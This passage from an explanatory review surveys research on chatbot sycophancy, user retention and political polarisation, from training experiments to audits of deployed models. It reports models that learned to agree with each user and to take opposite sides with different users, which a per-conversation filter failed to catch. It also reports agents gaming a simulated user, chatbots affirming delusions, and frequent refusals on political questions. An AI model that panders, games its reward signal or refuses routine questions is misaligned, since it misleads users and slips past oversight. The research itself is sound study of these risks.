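Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They expected this filter to catch conversations from only one of the four political groups, because the replies to the other three were not especially harmful. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot detect that the chatbot has taken the opposite side with someone else. Scores on standard sycophancy tests also changed little after training, even for some of the most harmful models.

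The two experiments differ mainly in who judges a message and what the model knows about them:

| | Election speeches | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the model learns | A majority of twenty voters | The user who receives the reply |
| What the model knows about the audience | Nothing about individual voters | Hints about the user's politics |
| What it learned | Slightly more populist wording | More agreement with each user |
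| What determines the political position | The candidate's biography | The user's message |

Both results loosely fit the retention calculations, but neither experiment measured retention. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not noticeably increase harmful behaviour. No one has yet tested whether a chatbot would learn to make users more extreme so that they kept coming back.

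### What real feedback rewards

Research since 2024 has partly filled one gap by examining what real people approve of. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built from a million conversations with Meta AI, a tenth of which had received a "love" reaction. The replies it scored highest were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The feedback seems to have contained little information on which political position users preferred.

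*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether real users ever reward the kind of harmful reply that Williams and colleagues had simulated. It examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's stories of persecution. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average.

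The harmful preferences in the simulation do exist among real users, but they are not typical. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so the ratings may not represent all users.

The more ordinary preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

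The results varied more when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. The difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website compare models, and 2.3 points against agreement in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The same training method could therefore teach a model to agree with these users or to correct them, depending on who supplies the ratings and what the researchers ask them to judge.

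Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from another language model. When the scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rules downplayed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, but randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

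Personal information about the user had a larger effect and required no further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

A language model asked to act as a voter may exaggerate that voter's views. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on messages that used persuasion techniques. When told to answer as left-wing or right-wing social media users, the models became more polarised in their support for the messages. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) gave models real users' posts to imitate and found that the models amplified the more extreme and emotional parts. Training on such an audience could reward partisan language more than real people would.

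Simulated groups can also be too agreeable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that simulated social media discussions often end in consensus rather than the conflict seen on real platforms. The direction of the error therefore depends on the set-up, and researchers can't correct their results just by subtracting a known bias.

A model trained with simulated users can also learn the simulator's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that AI agents practising tasks with a simulated user improved their training scores while their real competence fell, because they had adapted to that simulator's habits. Making the simulated user's behaviour more varied reduced the problem. Twenty characters played by one model, as in the election task, provide less variety than twenty people would.

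The simulated audiences also never changed their opinions, so these experiments cannot show whether a trained model polarises its users. The audiences could not leave either, because the voters had to choose one of two speeches and the users with political questions rated a single reply. Real users can leave, or change how they use a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. They would probably engage less, but could still count towards retention.

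## Experiments on people who talk with agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Individual replies can polarise users if agreement both brings people back and makes their opinions more extreme. Researchers cannot settle either point with simulated users, but in 2025 and 2026 several teams had real people talk with chatbots given hidden instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral.

### Political opinions after one conversation

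The most direct test comes from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, who ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. There were four versions of the conversation:

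- a sycophantic chatbot affirmed the participant's view of gun control
- a disagreeable chatbot questioned that view and raised other perspectives
- a chatbot without special instructions discussed gun control
- a chatbot in the control group talked about owning dogs and cats

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that attitude extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell by 2.28 points with the disagreeable one, compared with the control group. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot without special instructions did not make people significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

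Without the conversation about pets as a comparison, the gap of about 5 points between the two political chatbots could have come entirely from the disagreeable one making people more moderate. If people on both sides of an issue become more extreme, they also end up further apart.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across all three experiments, people preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to interact with them over the disagreeable ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the model of AI advice, users discount bias that they expect, but people who mistake agreement for neutrality have no reason to do so.

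### One-sided facts and validation

In the retention calculations, a chatbot that mirrors a user does not change the user's opinion. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, helps explain why real users' opinions changed anyway. Rathje and colleagues used two versions of both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots, one that supplied facts and one that did not.

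When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up more extreme after talking with the sycophantic one than with the disagreeable one, but without facts there was no difference. How much people enjoyed the conversation, by contrast, depended on validation. Someone who already supports gun control and hears three new arguments for it has more reasons than before, even if the chatbot never takes a stronger position. A model that represents each reply by a single number leaves out these added reasons.

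The result weakens the case that designing chatbots for retention leads to extremism. If people return to a chatbot because they enjoy it, designing for retention favours validation, but opinions become more extreme only if the chatbot also gives one-sided facts. This may often happen in political conversations, since users ask for information and a model that has learned to agree can easily pick the facts that suit them. A company could instead combine a validating tone with balanced facts, but the experiment did not test this combination, so it is unclear whether people would enjoy it as much.

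Finding no difference between the chatbots without facts is also weaker evidence than finding one between the chatbots with facts. If the five groups were similar in size, each had fewer than 240 people, so a small effect could easily have been missed.

### Personal disputes and the 13 per cent figure

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal life. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed the action in 39 per cent of cases, and the models did so in about 87 per cent on average.

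Cheng and colleagues describe this as 48 per cent more (49 per cent in the abstract), which understates the gap because the difference is in percentage points. A 48 per cent increase on the human rate of 39 per cent would give only 58 per cent, but a chart caption in The Decoder puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. The models also endorsed the user's behaviour in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

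Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of an approving chatbot compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

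| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real past dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Approval in the reply affected people's judgement of the dispute. Giving the reply a warm, human-like tone or telling people that a person had written it did not change the size of the effect. Cheng and colleagues did not study both parties to the same quarrel, but each could ask the same chatbot and come away more convinced that they were right.

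The paper reports that participants were 13 per cent more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. This figure is the relative difference in participants' average rating of how likely they were to come back with similar questions. Fortune (2026) misread it as meaning that 13 per cent more people would use the chatbot again. In the live chats, the average was 0.61 points higher for the sycophantic chatbot, which implies a rating of about 5.3 instead of 4.7. Nobody recorded whether participants did come back. The result therefore shows a preference that could raise retention, but a company could not use it to predict how many users would remain after thirty days.

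Another limit is that Cheng and colleagues compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones and had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Approving replies may have raised people's conviction, disapproving replies may have lowered it, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, and filtered its replies to remove validating language. In their 1,099-person study of conflicts, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This suggests that disapproval caused some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

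### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can also move people towards the centre. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,035 Americans for their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Each participant wrote a few sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme, and GPT-4o mini then argued against their position. The chatbot was blunt with some participants. With others it acknowledged their points, and in most of these conversations it also asked questions and listened. A control group chatted about firefighters.

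Across both experiments, people who met counterarguments became less extreme than the control group by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The first experiment on its own found no significant difference. Bluntness made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations with the blunt chatbot and 0.27 with the one that listened.

The change looks larger in the raw ratings. On a scale where the most extreme position scores 5, the average fell from 4.09 to 3.54 in the first experiment and from 4.05 to 3.42 in the second. But these averages include the control group, who talked about firefighters. The counterarguments account for only about 0.3 points, which implies that the control group also became less extreme, by roughly 0.3 or 0.4 points. Such a shift is expected when researchers pick each person's most extreme answer and ask again, because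 some of those answers were unusually extreme by chance.

Tone mattered far more for whether people wanted to come back. Participants were 1.35 standard deviations more willing to talk again with the chatbot that listened than with the blunt one. Judging by the spread of the ratings, this is probably more than two points on a seven-point scale, whereas approval raised the stated likelihood of returning by 0.61 in the live chats about personal disputes. The two studies covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a chatbot can disagree with its users and keep many of them if it is courteous. Hruschka and Appel did not test a chatbot that agreed with users, so their study doesn't show how many users a chatbot would lose by disagreeing courteously.

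The listening chatbot also made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group and 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot. So the blunt chatbot, which made people's positions more moderate, probably made them colder towards opponents.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar movement when people defended their own side. Its 527 participants either argued for their own view against an opposing chatbot, argued for the view they rejected against the chatbot, or wrote an essay alone. Those who defended their own view against the chatbot shifted 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who defended it in an essay. Those who argued for the view they rejected shifted less. Whether the chatbot treated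 the exchange as a debate or a friendly discussion made no significant difference to people defending their own view.

These results do not fit a strict confidence bound. Participants in Hruschka and Appel's study held views near the end of the scale, and opposing arguments still changed their views. However, they had to send at least six messages before the survey continued. Outside an experiment, some of them might have closed the window after the first reply.

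### How agreement can mislead a rational person

Agreement can mislead even a user who reasons well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider someone who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. After seeing some initial evidence d₀, this person picks a hypothesis h*, with a chance proportional to how probable it seems, and tells the chatbot. An honest chatbot would reply with new evidence drawn from the real world, but a sycophantic one replies with the kind of evidence one would expect if h* were true. The user mistakes this evidence for an unbiased sample.

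On average over many such users, the new evidence d₁ changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\bigr]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The left side is the average probability users give to hypothesis h after the reply, and the right side is the probability they gave it before. But individual users become more confident in whichever hypothesis they mentioned.

For example, suppose 1,000 people all believe that theory A is 60 per cent likely and theory B 40 per cent likely, and that 600 of them mention A to the chatbot and 400 mention B. Each piece of evidence supports A 80 per cent of the time if A is true and 20 per cent of the time if B is true. The chatbot chooses evidence as if the theory each person mentioned were true, so 560 people get evidence for A, which raises their belief in A to 86 per cent, and 440 get evidence for B, which lowers their belief in A to 27 per cent. The average is still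 60 per cent. If the chatbot keeps supporting the theory each person first mentioned, about 600 people end up almost certain of A and 400 almost certain of B.

A population that began in complete agreement has split into two confident camps, without overshoot or any bias towards A or B. An honest chatbot would have led all 1,000 people to the true theory. But the split depends on people mentioning different theories. If everyone mentioned the theory they thought more likely, all 1,000 would become certain of A, whether or not it was true. Certainty also differs from extremism, because a person can be completely sure of a moderate position.

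Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Many people's first guess in such puzzles is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits that guess, while 2, 8, 14 refutes it.

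| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, instructed to praise the participant's thinking, had a discovery rate of 11.8 per cent. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence is large. The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed guesses. But in the gun control experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. The two studies used different models and measured different things. As Batista and Griffiths point out, a number puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and people's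 political beliefs may be harder to change.

The puzzle experiment also gave some evidence of people leaving, which most of these experiments could not observe. Of those who saw random sequences, 16.1 per cent did not give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who saw confirming ones. Some may have given up when the chatbot kept contradicting their guesses. This evidence is weak because a paid five-minute task is a poor model of returning to an app for a month.

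### Three weeks of conversations

These experiments measured all their effects on political extremity straight after a conversation. If each conversation with a sycophantic chatbot added 2.68 points, a dozen would add about 32 and turn many moderates into extremists. But the effect could equally fade within a day, or stop growing once a user had heard the main arguments for their side. Zhu and colleagues held two sessions 14 days apart, but changed the political topic in between, so their experiment does not show how long an opinion change lasts.

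The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

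People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspective than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Sycophancy also did not reduce *intellectual humility*, the readiness to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge. These results are evidence against a steady rise in overconfidence, at least when people talk about personal problems.

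People did increasingly feel that the chatbot understood them. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. In the retention calculations, a chatbot that takes up users' time weakens the pull of the people around them. Here, that pull might weaken instead if people come to find friends less rewarding to talk to.

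Dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. About 84 per cent of participants completed all 12 sessions, but they received a bonus for doing so, which may have hidden any difference in how much they wanted to return.

Three weeks is also short compared with how long many people use a chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months. Their chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Commercial chatbots often store details from conversations, which can make them more likely to agree with users, according to Penn State. A political version of the three-week experiment, with memory switched on and participants free to stop, would be much closer to the situation described by the prediction about chatbots.

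### Do people prefer replies more extreme than their own views?

These experiments compared agreement with neutrality, disapproval or counterargument. None tested whether users would prefer a chatbot that went beyond their own position. The sycophantic chatbots may sometimes have done so, but the researchers did not place users' opinions and the chatbots' replies on the same scale. The experiments therefore show that many people prefer agreement to challenge, but not how far beyond their own position, if at all, they would most like a chatbot to go.

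Many people do not prefer an agreeable chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance, and the rest chose one of the other two. Those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that fitted its chatbot to each user could therefore have a reason to make it less agreeable for some of them.

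Most people's choices differ from what they say they want. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, respondents in a study by the Collective Intelligence Project wanted more challenge and correction from AI. Too much enthusiasm may also put people off. In research by Sun and Wang, described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people could often recognise excessive flattery, but many saw a chatbot as more authentic when it quietly adjusted its stance towards theirs in a neutral tone. This suggests that a chatbot's appeal peaks near the user's own position, although flattery is not the same as extremity.

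Other evidence leaves room for overshoot. *Political coherence and certainty as drivers of interpersonal liking* finds that people like someone more if that person's political views seem coherent and certain, even after accounting for how similar the views are to their own. In one of its experiments, participants judged invented Twitter users from six tweets on issues such as immigration and gun control. Someone who leans left on four of six issues might therefore like a person who leans left on all six. The paper is about how people judge other people, so it doesn't show whether they would return more often to a chatbot of that kind.

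The closest evidence from real chatbot use concerns delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, reports that Moore and co-workers found conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion or ascribed grand significance to it. Ascribing grand significance sounds like overshoot. But this is a correlation among unusual users, and people absorbed in a delusion may both write more and prompt such replies.

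Opinions could also become more extreme without any preference for overshoot. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which a chatbot affirms a hunch, the user becomes more confident and returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. *Technological folie à deux* simulated a similar loop with a language model playing a user who worried that colleagues had left them out of lunch, and the simulated user and the chatbot amplified each other's paranoia. If real users behaved this way, a chatbot that only agreed with what they had just said would be enough to produce extremes. In the three-week experiment, however, certainty did not grow from one session to the next. A loop might still form within a single conversation, or with a chatbot that remembers the previous one.

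## Audits of how deployed chatbots answer political users

In the experiments on users, researchers told the chatbots to agree or disagree, whereas audits examine how commercial chatbots treat political users without such instructions. A script or another language model usually plays the user. Two audits from March 2026 seem to contradict each other. One found that the major chatbots draw hardliners on both sides towards the middle, and the other found that ChatGPT and Grok tend to go along with what the user already believes.

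### The Financial Times analysis

John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used survey data on Americans' political views to test Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half of the users had no stated background, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched the simulated users to chatbots using data from the polling company YouGov on who uses which chatbot.

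Grok drew users towards the centre-right, and the other three chatbots drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Most people moved slightly left or right as a result, but hardliners on the chatbot's own side moved back towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners on both sides moderated on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

The audit did not measure opinion change in real people. According to James Rosen-Birch's critique in UnHerd (2026), it calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of their starting opinion x and the chatbot's reply r:

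$$x_{\text{new}}=0.8\,x+0.2\,r$$

As in the bounded-confidence models, averaging cannot produce a position more extreme than those being averaged. A user at the very end of the scale will move inwards if the chatbot is even slightly less emphatic, so the method almost guaranteed that the most extreme users would moderate. The result is better evidence about hardliners who started closer to the middle, since they could have moved either way.

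Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 per cent weight has no proper basis, because the study cited for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade. This casts doubt on the size of the shift but not its direction, which would be the same with any positive weight. The formula also leaves out Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts make people more extreme even if the chatbot's position is no stronger than theirs.

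Evidence from real people gives the Financial Times result little support. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no evidence that conversations with language models reduced partisan polarisation, although organised deliberation among citizens had done so. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, described by Tech and Social Cohesion, conversations with AI were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. But these are self-reports, and people can become more certain without becoming more extreme, for example when they get an accurate answer to a factual question.

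### What *AI Pandering* measured

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) made simulated users argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. A DeepSeek model played five political characters, from a left-wing activist to a right-wing populist, each in three tones (confrontational, curious and affirming). The study ran each combination 100 times. The characters argued for their views but never named their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it.

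The main measures were:

- **Agreement.** The simulated user ended the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had convinced the chatbot, and with another if it had given up.
- **Similarity.** A language model compared the meaning of the user's messages with that of the chatbot's replies.
- **Confidence.** After the conversation, the chatbot rated from 0 to 100 how confident people can be in three claims, such as that the 2020 US election was secure.
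- **Sources.** The chatbot recommended news outlets, and the researchers checked whether their political leaning matched the user's.

*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. But a chatbot could count as convinced even if it had agreed with the user from the start. For example, the mainstream conservative character believed that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, while the mainstream liberal believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could endorse both without changing its position or contradicting itself.

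The agreement measure also depends on how easily the simulated user is satisfied. According to a longer version of the *AI Pandering* abstract, pandering was strongest with extreme and confrontational characters. But in the breakdown by codeword, confrontational users reported agreement less often than affirming users with the same politics, perhaps because they were harder to please.

The factual questions give clearer evidence because they were worded the same for everyone. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave the most conservative characters a flat "no" in about 60 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with over 85 per cent for centrists and liberals. The remaining replies were typically hedged, mentioning concerns or allegations before saying that there was no evidence. ChatGPT's answers on whether vaccines do more harm than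 good did not vary with the character's politics, and Grok's hardly did.

Recommendations varied more than answers to factual questions, so two users could get similar answers but very different reading lists. For example, 98 per cent of Grok's recommendations of the left-wing author Naomi Klein went to the most left-wing character.

Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because their characters expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most real users would. Also, the ChatGPT model they tested was GPT-4o, the model that received the sycophantic update in April 2025.

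### The check against real conversations

To see whether chatbots also adapt to real users, Bisbee and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 held through a free website. They listed 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's side and the chatbot's side of each conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to 1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective.

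The chatbots' language partly followed the user's. Across 7,674 political conversations, a 1-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. Between conversations by the same user, the associated difference was 0.42 points.

This is a correlation, and a chatbot may repeat a user's term without sharing the user's view. But an experiment suggests that wording can affect a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models pairs of questions that differed only in terms of this kind. Changing the term reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for models with public weights and 4.2 per cent for closed commercial models.

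### How a chatbot can follow its users and still moderate them

The two audits ask different questions. *AI Pandering* asks whether replies change with the user's politics, and the Financial Times analysis asks whether replies are less extreme than the user. Both can be true. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1 and the chatbot's reply to a user with opinion x is

$$r=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

This is the formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues used for edited posts, but m is now how strongly the chatbot's reply follows the user's opinion, and ν is the opinion at which the two match exactly. If m is 0, everyone gets the same reply. If m is 1, the reply matches each user's opinion, and if m is above 1, the reply is further from ν than the user's opinion for users on either side of ν.

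Take a centre-right chatbot with ν at 0.2 and m at 0.5, and apply the Financial Times weights:

| User's opinion | Chatbot's reply | User's new opinion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.35 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

This chatbot sides with whichever user it is talking to, left-wing or right-wing, so an audit that measured agreement would find pandering. Yet both users become less extreme, and the centrist moves slightly to the right. Burn-Murdoch found the same pattern for Grok.

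The chatbot still moderates users less when it follows them. The distance between two users shrinks by 20 per cent if m is 0, by 10 per cent if m is 0.5, and not at all if m is 1. Under this formula, the chatbot drives users apart only if m is above 1.

Differences in method could also explain the conflict. The Financial Times used survey topics, whereas *AI Pandering* looked at sources and confidence as well as positions. Audits also differ in whether they state the user's ideology or leave the chatbot to infer it, and in whether they use a single reply or a long conversation. Later audits allow a rough test of each explanation.

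### Survey questions, stated politics and longer conversations

Models can adapt to the person asking even when they are answering survey questions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions with and without a sentence about who was asking. Without that sentence, the models' answers to 500 questions that divide American partisans were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of items. This share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

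Answers may have shifted more for conservatives partly because the models already leaned left and had less room to move further that way. The questions that stated no background may not have been neutral. The models usually identified the asker as a researcher or pollster, and in 75 per cent of cases they gave the typical Democrat's answer as the one this person wanted. An audit that states no background may therefore measure how a model answers a presumed researcher or pollster.

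The shift to the right did not make the models extreme. On another test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 moved from −1.26 to 0.73 when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, which put it right of centre but closer to the centre than before.

Newer models also answer differently depending on the user's stated politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

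Users need not state their ideology, however. The characters in *AI Pandering* never did, and neither did the users in a large audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). Those users revealed their views on one topic through ordinary conversation, and every system tested could then estimate their political position.

Longer conversations often lead to more agreement. In Timoneda's audit, users made four statements about abortion before asking for the chatbot's opinion. With each statement, DeepSeek's and Mistral's replies to strongly conservative users differed more from their replies to strongly liberal users. The statements also became more forceful, so the change cannot be attributed to length alone. In *AI Pandering*, the similarity between user and chatbot rose only slightly with each further exchange.

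### Six chatbots and five topics

Timoneda's audit comes closest to deciding between the two findings. In July 2026, it tested systems from six developers in 7,500 conversations, with the user's politics assigned at random. Users revealed their views, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, then pressed twice for a direct answer. Replies that set out both sides without taking a position counted as refusals.

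The systems behaved very differently on abortion. In the table, 0 means abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases. The averages include only answers that took a position.

| System | Refusals | Lowest and highest average for any user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
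| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | not given |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 fits both earlier findings. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, so its position depended on the user but was less extreme than theirs. If these users started at 10 and 0, the Financial Times weights would move them to 9.68 and 0.96, reducing the distance between them from 10 to 8.7. If GPT-5.5 had instead given both users 6.79, its average answer when it knew nothing about the user, the distance would have fallen to 8.

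DeepSeek's answers would hardly have moderated conservatives. When it took a position with strongly conservative users, its answers averaged 0.09, almost a total ban, and Grok's averaged 0.07. If these users would have allowed some exceptions, these answers were more extreme than their own views. But both systems refused most of the time, so the averages come from a minority of conversations.

Refusals can make very different systems look equally moderate. If an audit gives every refusal the centrist score of 5, Gemma appears perfectly centrist, and DeepSeek's strongly partisan answers barely affect its average. Claude also looks centrist, although it took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in no more than 5 per cent of its answers to any other group. Some of the positions it took with those conservative users were liberal and some conservative, so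 it did not consistently agree with them.

The chatbots' answers depended as much on the topic as on the system. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral kept to the scientific consensus with every user. Gemma refused to take a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78 on a scale where 10 is the consensus, compared with 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright.

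GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, although both were also among the models being tested. The main results held using either model's scores alone. On a sample of 700 answers, a human coder's scores correlated with theirs at 0.74, which is good but leaves room for error in individual answers.

### Two versions of Grok

A chatbot's treatment of users can change between versions. Timoneda had tested Grok 3 with the same abortion script in February 2026, so its answers could be compared with Grok 4.3's from July. One language model judged both sets of answers.

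When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with strongly conservative users, with answers averaging 0.83, but it no longer agreed with strongly liberal ones. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed it.

Counting refusals as 5 would have hidden most of the change, because the average would have fallen only from 5.10 to 4.72. The new version was less tailored to each user and leaned more to one side. The prediction about chatbots describes a similar drift in a shared position, but the audit contains no evidence that retention caused this one. Timoneda notes that the change fits the public political aims of xAI, Grok's developer, but that outsiders cannot tell from an audit whether it was intentional.

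### Why chatbots moderate, and whether they will continue to

MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* attributes the moderation partly to training data. Chatbots learn from sources such as Wikipedia, so their default answers tend to stay near a broad consensus. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that such sources matter. In its simulated debates, four language models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Further training on matching articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, could largely remove or reverse this preference, depending on the text used.

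Training data may therefore explain a chatbot's default political position, but it does little to guarantee that the chatbot will stay moderate, because a developer can change the data, and further training costs much less than building a new model.

Burn-Murdoch's explanation is commercial. Hvylya reports his argument that social media companies profit from sensational content, whereas AI companies compete to offer accurate and objective tools and can face liability for harmful answers. This fits the results on climate change and vaccines, where false answers are easy to identify, but it applies less well to abortion, where accuracy does not determine which side to take.

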